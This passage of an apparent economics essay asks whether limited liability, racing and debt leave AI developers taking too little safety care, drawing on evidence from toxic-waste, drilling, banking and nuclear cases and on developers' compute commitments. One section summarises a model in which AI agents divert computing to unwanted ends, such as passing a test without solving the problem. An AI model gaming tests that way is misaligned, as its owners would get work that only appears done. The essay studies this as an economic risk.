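A company also has to decide whether to build a dangerous product at all. Suppose a developer with no debts can choose between two projects. One would certainly leave it worth $100 billion. The other has a 60% chance of leaving it worth $200 billion and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that makes it worthless and costs outsiders $500 billion.

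Shareholders would get $120 billion on average from the gamble, so they prefer it to the sure $100 billion. Society would have a 60% chance of gaining $200 billion and a 40% chance of losing $500 billion, for an average loss of $80 billion. The gamble is $180 billion worse for society than the sure project. If shareholders had to cover the outside loss, they would refuse the gamble.

Shareholders would accept any chance of success above 50%, while society would need about 86%. The shareholders' threshold would still be 50% if the outside loss were $5 trillion instead of $500 billion.

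This is risk shifting, like the gamble at lenders' expense described earlier. Lenders can charge more interest when they expect a company to gamble, but the people who would bear this outside loss never made a deal with the company, so they can't charge it for the risk.

The example assumes that shareholders care only about their average return, which is roughly true of someone who holds small stakes in many companies. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company might well prefer the sure $100 billion, so a large personal stake can discourage gambles that dispersed shareholders would welcome. But founders who have built AI developers have shown an unusual willingness to take risks.

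### Whether a trillion-dollar company has enough to lose

The leading AI developers are worth more than ten thousand times the $100 million that Shavell's electricity company had, so they may already have enough to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether they could pay $20 billion in damages, which he took to be about the most that insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but that OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to. Anthropic now has enough cash and short-term investments to pay that sum six times over.

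In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024), who works for a company that insures AI products, called developers partly judgment-proof, though he also doubted that more liability would always make them more careful. He later changed his mind and expected that, for rare but enormous losses, raising the limit on liability far above about $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. If he is right, a developer with $1.5 trillion to lose already takes nearly all the care that liability could produce. He gave no data for this, and on the invented curve above, care keeps rising well past that point. Even if he is right, the same developer could still choose the wrong projects.

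The strength of the incentive also depends on the size of the loss. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm within five years. They defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could survive a $100 billion award, but damages for a million deaths, at $13 million each, would be $13 trillion, more than eight times its value. Developers may therefore have almost the right incentives to prevent some events that meet this definition and very weak incentives to prevent others.

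Reputation and regulation also give the company reasons to be careful. After a disaster, customers could leave and a government could shut the company down, even if no court held it liable. Suppose the company escapes liability nine times in ten, but expects to lose a third of its value from these other consequences whenever it does. Its average loss from a disaster then rises from $150 billion to $600 billion, so it spends $2.5 billion on care instead of $1.1 billion, which leaves a 0.17% chance of a disaster.

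But these losses cannot push spending above $3.4 billion. The company's $1.5 trillion market value in the example already includes its reputation, its permission to operate and all the profits that investors expect from it, so if it loses all of that value in court, it has nothing more to lose. Reputation and regulation can make up for courts that fail to identify the company responsible, but not for harm that exceeds the company's value.

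Owners can lose more when the developer is part of a larger group. A disaster at Google DeepMind, for example, could also damage Alphabet's other businesses. But owners who expect a bailout have less to lose than the company's market value suggests, and Trout points out that governments cannot convincingly promise to let a vital industry fail. Managers may expect to leave before a rare disaster happens, which would give them less to lose than the owners.

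To roughly gauge how much the ceiling matters, Trout asked whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He guessed not, and concluded that competition and overconfidence affect care more than the inability to pay does. His intuition is plausible, but it concerns only two people. Evidence from other hazardous industries is a better test, because researchers can compare companies with more and less to lose.

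Owners and staff also have to live in the world that their company might damage, which gives them another reason to be careful. How strong that reason is depends on the disaster. If 1.5 million deaths were spread evenly over the world's eight billion people, an owner's chance of dying would be about 1 in 5,000. That danger is real, but small compared with the prospect of a fortune. A possible disaster that would kill everyone is a much stronger reason for care, but only if owners and staff think they can prevent it, which they may doubt if several other companies are building the same thing.

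### Benefits that developers do not capture

Outsiders benefit from AI as well as being harmed by it. A scientist who pays $200 a month for a model that saves her $2,000 worth of work gains $1,800. If she uses it to find a new treatment, the patients benefit without paying the developer anything. Rivals copy successful ideas, and customers get lower prices. A developer that weighs its costs against only its own revenue may therefore invest too little.

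These benefits can make an otherwise bad gamble worthwhile for society. Suppose success in the risky project above would also bring outsiders $400 billion in benefits that the developer could not charge for. Society's average result would improve from a loss of $80 billion to a gain of $160 billion, which is better than the sure project's $100 billion. If the sure project brings outsiders nothing, the risky project is better for society whenever its success would bring them more than $300 billion. The shareholders' decision to gamble would then be right for society, even though they would be ignoring both the largest benefit and the largest cost.

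Shareholders can also reject projects that society would want. They would turn down one that cost $100 billion and earned the company $80 billion, even if it brought outsiders another $300 billion. In 2024, Trout cited concern about losing such projects as one reason to keep liability insurance affordable.

A developer can build too little AI, because it doesn't capture all the benefits, and also take too little care, because outsiders bear some of the losses. These two problems don't cancel out. Paying the developer to train more models would not make it test each one more thoroughly. The benefits to outsiders even strengthen the case for care, since a disaster that destroyed the industry would also end those benefits.

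Developers do not capture all the benefits of their safety research. Trout argues that much of this research consists of ideas that are expensive to discover and cheap to copy. A developer that finds a reliable way to control its models pays the whole cost, while competitors get much of the value. Trout infers that developers do too little exploratory safety work. This inference is based on the general economics of research, not on measurements of AI developers' spending. If it is correct, underinvestment is probably worse in safety than in AI as a whole.

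### What competition does to care

The example so far assumes that the developer acts as if it had no rivals. Suppose instead it believes there is a 90% chance that a rival will cause the same ruinous disaster regardless of what the developer does. Its own precautions would then protect its $1.5 trillion only in the remaining 10% of cases. It would cut its spending on precautions from $3.4 billion to $1.1 billion, just as it would if it had a 90% chance of escaping liability, and its own chance of causing a disaster would rise from 0.067% to 0.67%.

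This reasoning is partly right for a single developer, because if a rival is about to cause a disaster, precautions elsewhere are worth less to society too. But when every developer reasons this way, each treats the others' recklessness as fixed, although together they could change it. Owners' fear of dying in the disaster doesn't solve this problem, because an owner who expects rivals to go ahead gains little safety by holding back and gives up the profits.

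The argument applies only to a disaster that would ruin everyone, whoever caused it. If two companies' models might each help with a different attack, one company's carelessness doesn't make the other's precautions pointless. The careful company might even win the careless one's customers. But public anger could spread to the whole industry, as it did to American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If so, each developer's reputation would depend partly on how its rivals behave.

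Competition also discourages care, because a developer that takes time for safety can lose the market to a rival that doesn't. Imagine two developers racing for a market worth $100 billion. If both take time for safety, each has an even chance of winning and averages $50 billion. If only one skips safety, it finishes first but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the market, so it averages $70 billion and its rival gets nothing. If both skip safety and the risk of disaster is still 30%, each averages $35 billion.

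| | Rival takes care | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | $50bn | $0 |
| Developer skips safety | $70bn | $35bn |

Skipping safety pays better for each developer whatever its rival does, so both skip it. They average $35 billion each, when they could have had $50 billion each if both had been careful.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) used a more elaborate race of this kind to study private regulators. When the risk of disaster was low, skipping precautions made the companies better off as a group, because they finished sooner. When the risk was high, they chose to be careful even without a regulator. At intermediate risk, in a "dilemma zone", they skipped precautions even though they would have done better if all had been careful. Bova and colleagues measured society's interest as the sum of the companies' payoffs. Including harm to outsiders would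 make skipping precautions look worse for society without changing the companies' choices, so the real zone would be wider.

A shortage of money can make the race worse. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose all their future profits if the company fails. Owners may take more care than society needs if the main threat to the company is a large damages award. But if the main threat is poor profits, spending on care makes failure more likely, and the company takes less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout thought that most AI start-ups feared falling behind more than a rare accident. That may describe OpenAI, which has heavy losses, better than Anthropic, which now has spare cash.

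Developers that lead a race also tend to worry too little about risk. If ten developers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same danger, the one with the lowest estimate will usually move fastest. That developer may have underestimated the danger even if the average estimate was right. Trout described this in 2024 as a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overvalued the item. A related danger is that every developer may think itself more responsible than its rivals and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead.

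Competition improves the kinds of safety that customers notice, such as whether a model invents facts or breaks their software. Customers are much less likely to notice a precaution against an event that may never happen. As evidence that developers neglect such precautions, Trout cites press reports of hurried tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that many specialists see a shortage of safety work, but it doesn't show how much of that shortage is due to competition.

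The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted rated competition among developers and states as one of the two most severe of 24 AI risks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. These ratings are averages of personal judgements, and the experts could count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most exposed to AI risks, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for reducing them.

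### When investors share the loss but ignore their effect on it

Owners also neglect common dangers for reasons other than limited liability. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, describes an economy in which owners share fully in the damage and may still invest too much.

In his model, companies buy computing capacity and let AI agents decide how to use it. The agents do some useful work but divert the rest of the capacity to something their owners don't want, such as passing a test without solving the problem it was supposed to measure. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely. Investors allow for this loss when they value a company, but they take its probability as given because each company is so small that its own investment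 has almost no effect on that probability.

In an economy with only one sector, companies usually install too much AI capacity. When they all expand together, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages agents to divert more capacity. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which reduces the expected reward for useful work and encourages still more diversion. In Pinter's numerical example, companies install one unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. The gap disappears if owners can stop their agents from diverting any capacity.

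The result can reverse in one part of a two-sector economy. In Pinter's example, the final product combines software with consumer devices. More AI capacity in the device sector increases the supply of devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, and agents in the software sector divert less. If this reduction exceeds any extra diversion in the device sector, the expansion makes everyone safer. Device makers ignore that benefit when they decide how much to invest, so they may invest too little.

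In Pinter's main two-sector calculation, agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. People would gain from slightly less capacity in the first sector and slightly more in the second. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the agents' incentives, and a small expansion of the low-diversion sector helped in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, it helped even though it increased total diversion, because the extra production was worth more than the extra risk. The exception disappears when customers can easily substitute one sector's product for the other's.

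Pinter's model fits the many companies that use AI better than the few that develop it. A developer as large as OpenAI or Google can hardly believe that its decisions don't affect the common risk, so it should take more of that risk into account than the tiny companies in the model do. It would still count only its own share of the damage. The size of the problem is also unknown. Pinter asked several AI models for rough estimates of the inputs, and their central answers implied a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss over a year. Those are guesses, and some of the AI models' more pessimistic scenarios implied a chance above 60%.

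In Pinter's model, owners can also pay to check their agents' work. More checking does not always help, because it raises useful production and therefore wages, which partly restores the agents' reason to divert. Moving a little money from new capacity to checking does help, provided all companies do it together.

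## What other hazardous industries show

In theory, a company takes less care when its owners have less to lose. Nobody can test this on AI developers, because there are only a few of them and none has caused a catastrophe. Researchers can better test it in older industries, where courts and legislatures have sometimes changed how much owners could lose at some companies but not at similar ones.

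### Parent companies and toxic waste

The 1980 US law known as Superfund requires whoever owned or operated a toxic site to pay for cleaning it up, even after the site has closed. Clean-ups on the government's priority list cost an average of $43 million each. Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries, which are companies owned by a parent company. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may try to collect from the parent, but the parent, as a shareholder, normally has limited liability.

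Until 1998, a parent company's liability for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. In regions with about half the plants, federal appeals courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere held them liable only if they had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable only for such abuse or if it had run the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents in the stricter regions protection that parents elsewhere already had.

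Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to compare plants that had the same parent but were in different regions. In the five years after the ruling, plants for which the parent had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Plants in the same regions without a parent company, which therefore gained nothing from the ruling, showed no increase.

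The affected plants also became 15% to 17% less likely to report changing their production processes to reduce waste. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have taken less care rather than produced more. The changes were concentrated in subsidiaries with poor payment records, whose parents were most likely to need the protection. They were also larger where the parent was close to financial distress, or where its executives' pay rose most with swings in the share price.

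The main doubt concerns how Akey and Appel measured pollution. Nearly 85% of their records show no ground releases, while a few show enormous ones. To handle both, they added one pound to every figure and took the logarithm. On this scale, a plant that goes from zero to 100 pounds counts almost seven times as much as one that goes from 100,000 to 200,000 pounds. The 5% to 9% increase is a percentage of the average logarithm, so it does not mean that plants released 5% to 9% more pounds.

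Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran the simplest version of the test on the same data with a Poisson regression, which estimates the proportional change in pounds of pollution without taking logarithms. They estimated a fall of about 5%, with a margin of error from a fall of roughly 27% to a rise of 25%. The ruling's effect on total pollution is therefore unknown, though this result does not refute Akey and Appel. Cohn and colleagues did not rerun the result on waste reduction. That result is better evidence that protecting parent companies reduced care, because it uses a yes-or-no measure of whether a plant reported an improvement, which needs no logarithm.

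### Oil and gas drillers in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, someone has to plug it, or it may leak into groundwater. A small driller could run a well until it was nearly dry, go bankrupt and leave the plugging to the state. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond or similar guarantee that would pay for the plugging if the driller didn't. The amounts were modest; a driller with ten wells or fewer could comply with a $25,000 bond.

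Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next. Each driller had to comply when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned each driller's renewal month long before, so drillers could not choose when the rule applied to them.

In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of drilling companies left the industry, compared with 10% to 17% in each of the previous four years. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%. The smallest four-fifths of companies also cut their output by about 5%.

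The drillers that left after the change abandoned far fewer wells. Among small companies, Boomhower counted about nine abandoned wells for every 100 leases before the rule and three afterwards. Across the state, the number fell from about 16 a month to about three. He put the damage from each abandoned well at roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, though he warned that this figure depends on many strong assumptions. If it is right, the reduction prevented nearly $19 million in damage a year.

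Conduct also improved among drillers that were still producing. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a third at small companies, when each company is weighted by its number of leases, but did not change noticeably at large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this pattern, because large drillers could already pay for the damage they might do, so the bond gave them little new to lose.

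The figures for blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, are less certain. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69% in Texas, or by 51% after allowing for changes in neighbouring Louisiana. But Boomhower could not reliably match many blowouts to companies, so he could not show that small drillers caused the fall. The violations figure has a different weakness, because he measured the change from the passage of the law, nine months before any driller needed a bond. The law can explain that change only if some drillers prepared early.

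Besides exposing owners to losses, the bond gave insurers a reason to check on drillers. Insurers set their prices according to a driller's finances and safety record, so a careless company paid more or could not get a bond at all. Some of the improvement came from companies changing their behaviour, and some from the worst ones leaving and better ones taking over their production. Both benefited the public, but we can't tell from the Texas results how much owners would have changed if they had faced larger losses without an insurer checking on them.

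### Moving the hazard to a company with less to lose

A company that faces more liability can respond by giving the dangerous work to someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposure to substances that cause disease decades later. A large company that does such work may face enormous claims. If a small, separate company does it, that company may have few assets or have closed by the time the workers fall ill.

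Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made this kind of separation more attractive. Ringleb and Wiggins linked the new rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky parts of the US economy. In their best-known estimate, the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

That figure is hard to interpret because small companies enter an industry for many reasons. Hamilton (2000) showed that greater liability can attract small, high-cost companies to a market with little competition even if none of them plans to escape its debts. For example, liability can lead the dominant companies to produce less, which leaves customers for newcomers. Ringleb and Wiggins observed companies entering, but they did not observe large companies deciding to hand over their hazardous work.

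In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found that low-value oil and gas wells tend to pass to low-value companies. The wells then produce about as much as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. This can happen without the buyer or seller intending it, because a well near the end of its life is worth more to a company that does not expect to pay for closing it.

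Large, solvent companies can also decide that the risk of liability is worth taking. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) used internal documents to study DuPont, a chemical company that for decades released a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around $1 billion. Shapira and Zingales concluded that DuPont's managers had known of the danger, and that polluting had still made financial sense when they decided to continue, because they could reasonably expect to escape detection or to pay only much later.

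### Bank shareholders who could lose more than they invested

From the 1860s to the 1930s, many American bank shareholders had double liability. If a bank failed, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to another $100 towards repaying depositors. This rule applied to all national banks, but states set their own rules for the banks they chartered, and some kept ordinary limited liability. As a result, owners of banks that did similar business could face different losses.

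Esty (1998), in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks under stricter liability rules held a smaller proportion of risky assets. They were also less likely to add risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when shareholders with limited liability have the most to gain from taking risks. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks in states with double liability took less risk in calm periods, but not when many banks were in trouble.

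The largest comparison, *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2019), covers about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than banks whose shareholders could lose more than they had invested. The result held when the study used national banks, which had the same liability rule in every state, to account for differences between local economies.

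Double liability may help banks survive crises without making their owners more careful, because depositors who expect shareholders to help repay them have less reason to panic. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, found that depositors were slower to leave banks with double liability during the Depression, but found no evidence that these banks had taken less risk beforehand. The better-protected depositors may also have monitored their banks less. The evidence across studies is therefore more consistent on the benefits of double liability than on its effect on owners' behaviour.

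*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) provides a more direct test, using New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in marriages that began after the laws passed. Bankers who married after that had less family wealth at risk if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Depositors were unlikely to choose a bank by its managers' wedding dates, so their panic or calm is less likely to explain the result. However, the study covers people who ran the banks, not distant shareholders.

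Double liability was also hard to enforce. According to a history by the legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, receivers, the officials who wound up failed national banks, collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders. Many shareholders had lost their other savings in the same crisis.

### Whether the kind of owner matters

Owners can differ in how strongly they push for risk even when the same liability rule covers them all. *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) compared large listed banks in 48 countries by how large a fall in profits each could absorb before becoming insolvent, relative to how much its profits usually varied. Banks whose largest owner had a bigger share of the profits were, on average, closer to insolvency.

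The proposed explanation is that managers prefer to be cautious because their jobs and reputations depend on one bank, while shareholders gain from risks that depositors or the government partly bear. A large owner has the power to make managers take those risks. Deposit insurance was associated with more risk mainly at banks with such an owner. This finding counts against treating Elon Musk's large stake in SpaceX as a reason to expect caution with other people's money. However, the comparison between banks was not a natural experiment, and owners who like risk may have bought large stakes in banks that were already risky.

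*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) compares greenhouse gas emissions at listed and private US companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies emitted less than similar listed ones and were less likely to incur penalties from the environmental regulator. Private companies backed by investment firms were no different from listed companies. This suggests that pressure from financial investors matters more than a stock exchange listing. If so, OpenAI, a private company with many outside investors, would be more like a listed company than a family business.

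Akey and Appel also found a stronger reaction among subsidiaries of listed companies, where their estimate for ground pollution was about 17%, nearly three times the figure for the whole sample. That estimate relies on the same disputed logarithm. Companies also choose whether to list, and those that need a lot of capital for dirty equipment may have more reason to do so. Shive and Forster found that listed companies with larger boards or more mutual fund ownership tended to have lower emissions, so their results do not mean that every kind of shareholder oversight increases pollution.

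### Nuclear plants sold to companies seeking profit

American nuclear power provides the best evidence that stronger profit incentives need not make a dangerous business less safe. Most reactors once belonged to utilities, and state regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. After some states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The new owners sold power at market prices and kept any extra profit. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

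*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, using events such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, workers' radiation exposure, and serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and by some measures it improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the accompanying mergers raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%, so the safety results did not come from running the plants less.

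A reactor has high fixed costs and cheap fuel, so an owner who sells power at market prices loses a lot of money every day it is shut. Fires, equipment failures and a dissatisfied regulator can all cause shutdowns. The new owners therefore had a stronger financial reason than the old ones to prevent ordinary faults. The federal regulator kept its own inspectors at every plant before and after the sales, so Hausman's results describe profit-seeking owners under close supervision.

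Her measures also give only indirect evidence about the worst accidents. No American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, so she could not compare meltdowns under the two kinds of owner. Fewer small faults probably make a serious accident less likely, because serious accidents usually begin with a smaller failure. But an owner could reduce the faults that interrupt production and still spend too little on a sea wall or a backup generator that it expects never to need.

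### What carries over to AI

Researchers could measure these effects because the harms were common. Texas recorded more than 500 blowouts between 1990 and early 2014. Suppose a new liability rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each of ten AI developers, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The average wait for a catastrophe at any of them would rise from about ten years to about 20. That would be a great improvement, but nobody could detect it by counting catastrophes in time for the finding to be useful. The percentages from Texas and Superfund therefore can't serve as estimates for AI.

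The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over. The Superfund evidence is especially relevant because the liability was uncertain and distant, and often arrived after a plant had closed. Parents still appear to have cut back on prevention once they were protected from this liability, which suggests that managers can respond to one they have never had to pay. Investors seem to have responded too. Around the Supreme Court hearing, shares in the parents with the most affected plants rose by roughly 1% relative to others, although they did not move again on the day of the decision.

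The contrast between small and large drillers also probably holds, but a developer worth $1.5 trillion resembles a large driller only when it could pay for the harm. It resembles a small one if the harm is a million deaths, valued at about $13 trillion. Doubling what its shareholders could lose, as banking law roughly did, would raise the total to $3 trillion, less than a quarter of the harm. The extra $1.5 trillion would also be hard to collect, because such a catastrophe would probably ruin many of the shareholders.

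Much of the improvement in Texas depended on insurers, and their role would be hard to replicate for AI. Insurers can judge a driller's risk from the record of thousands of other wells, and a $25,000 bond exposes them to only a small loss. They would have no record of similar losses before the first AI catastrophe, and Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover one. A catastrophe that struck many countries at once might also damage the courts, insurers and other companies that remain intact to deal with the consequences of local harm.

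The nuclear result should hold for AI failures that drive customers away, because they cost a developer revenue, as a shutdown does for a reactor's owner. It should not hold for a dangerous ability that causes no trouble until someone uses it, such as the ability to give competent help with a biological weapon. A model with that ability could be reliable and profitable until someone used it in an attack. Nuclear plants have also had decades of inspection, which may explain part of Hausman's result, and AI developers have had nothing comparable.

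Hazards tend to move to companies with less to lose regardless of how often disasters happen, so this pattern may be the one that applies most directly to AI. A company with few assets can't afford to train the most capable models, which limits how far a developer can separate itself from the risks of training. Using the models is much cheaper, so a developer could license one to a small company that runs it in a dangerous setting. A large group could also keep its AI work in a subsidiary with little money of its own. If courts made developers pay more for harm but allowed these arrangements, some of the danger would move to companies that could not pay.

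## What lenders and computing suppliers want

In Texas, insurers checked on drillers because a driller's failure would cost them money. Lenders and computing suppliers have a similar reason to check on AI developers. A lender is owed a fixed amount, so it gets nothing extra if the developer's value rises tenfold, but it can lose almost the whole loan if the developer fails. At 6% interest, one total loss cancels out a year's interest on about 17 sound loans. Lenders therefore prefer steady, predictable borrowers.

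Suppliers are usually a little less cautious than lenders, because they also hope to sell more next year, and a few own shares in the developers they supply.

### How debt can make shareholders reckless

Debt can have the opposite effect on the shareholders of the same company. Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and owes lenders 80. It can carry on as it is, or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave its assets worth 160 or 20.

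| | Shareholders | Lenders | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Gamble succeeds | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Gamble fails | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Average result of the gamble | 40 | 50 | 90 |

The gamble lowers the company's value by 10 on average, but it doubles the average value of the shareholders' claim. Shareholders keep the entire gain of 60 if it succeeds, but bear only 20 of the loss of 80 if it fails. Lenders bear the other 60.

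Shareholders' temptation to gamble depends on how much the company owes. If it owed only 10, they would average 80 with the gamble and have 90 without it, so they would refuse. They prefer this gamble only when the debt is above 40. They would prefer a riskier gamble, with equal odds of 180 or nothing, at any debt above 20.

Lenders who expect the gamble will lend only 50 in return for a promise of 80, even before charging interest. The shareholders therefore bear the cost of their own incentive to gamble, just as Jensen and Meckling's founder paid for her jet. Jensen and Meckling applied the same reasoning to debt and concluded that owners gain by restricting their own future choices.

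Debt can also stop shareholders from paying for a precaution that would benefit the company. Suppose a company owes 80 and is equally likely to be worth 100 or, if something goes wrong, 60. A precaution costing 12 would rule out the bad result and so raise the company's average value by 20. But half of that gain would go to the lenders, who would otherwise lose 20 half the time. Shareholders would gain only 10, so they won't pay 12. The economist Stewart Myers described this problem, now called debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977).

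### How lenders protect themselves

A covenant is a promise in a loan contract, such as a promise to keep debt below a set multiple of earnings or to send the lender accounts every quarter. A breach usually lets the lender demand early repayment, even if the company has never missed a payment. Lenders mostly use that right to renegotiate the loan. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) found that companies cut investment sharply after breaching a covenant. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) found that companies also became more likely to replace their chief executive after a breach. Covenants therefore give lenders an early view of a company's earnings, cash and debt, and some power to act on it.

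Collateral is property that the lender may seize and sell if the borrower defaults, so the lender has to know where it is and how much it would sell for. In November 2026, lenders financing chips for SpaceX tried to stop the company from launching those chips into orbit, where Musk wants to build data centres. El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas* reports that the lenders feared they could not recover the chips after a default. It is unclear whether the final contract included the ban. Their concern was reasonable, but it does not extend to model safety, because a lender can recover chips from a data centre on the ground whether or not the model trained on them is safe.

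Lenders can also commit money for short periods or release it in stages, so that the borrower has to keep satisfying them. Before each renewal or release, they can check whether the equipment has arrived and whether the company still looks able to repay. But if many lenders refuse to renew at the same time, they may bring down a company that could have survived.

If the company defaults, its creditors gain much of the control. In an American reorganisation, the managers often stay at first, but they need the court's permission for major decisions, and lenders can set conditions for supplying new money. Creditors then learn far more about the company than ordinary shareholders ever do. At an AI developer, the assets at stake would include the models. Creditors benefit from selling to the highest bidder, who might be less careful with a powerful model than the company that built it.

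### What the developers owe

Most of Anthropic's obligations are payments for computing, not loans. Of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, $70.7 billion is due in the year ending September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Anthropic can leave some of these contracts much more easily than others. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity, and can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). It also has about $161 billion of equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. Neither side can cancel those leases except after a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely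 on deals*.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, are far less binding. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying that under the original deal Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end it on 90 days' notice. Such a contract firmly commits Anthropic to only three months' payments, or $3.75 billion. In early November, $213.8 billion of Anthropic's total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, which leaves about $680 billion that looks firm.

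Even the firm part differs from a $680 billion loan, because a borrower has already received the lender's money, whereas Anthropic will receive computing in return for most of these payments. If Anthropic stopped paying, the suppliers could rent the capacity to someone else, though perhaps at a much lower price.

Other companies have borrowed to buy equipment for Anthropic. One of them, AI XPV Platform, exists only to buy racks of Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how AI XPV Platform raised $34.5 billion in commitments. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

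| Layer of debt | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Collects before B; Broadcom's guarantee |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Collects before B; Broadcom's guarantee |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | Collects last; no guarantee |

Broadcom guarantees the two safer layers of debt against up to $29 billion of losses. So the B holders, who supplied only 13% of the money, have the most reason to study Anthropic. For the other lenders, Broadcom's financial health matters at least as much as Anthropic's.

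Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to watch Anthropic, but it also makes money on the equipment whose financing it guarantees. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a second leasing vehicle, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom's maximum liability on that deal could reach about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which brings its possible losses on the two deals to $72 billion. The ratings agency Moody's warned the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School said suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

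SpaceX's debts are more conventional. Before it absorbed xAI and the social network X, those two businesses had $17.5 billion of debt that cost about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 10%. In June SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds that cost about $1.5 billion a year, or 6%, according to NDTV's *SpaceX Sells $25 Billion In Bonds To Cut Elon Musk's Interest Burden*. It used the money to repay a temporary loan that had paid off xAI's older debts. The new bonds have no collateral and fall due between 2031 and 2056, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Falls Overnight*.

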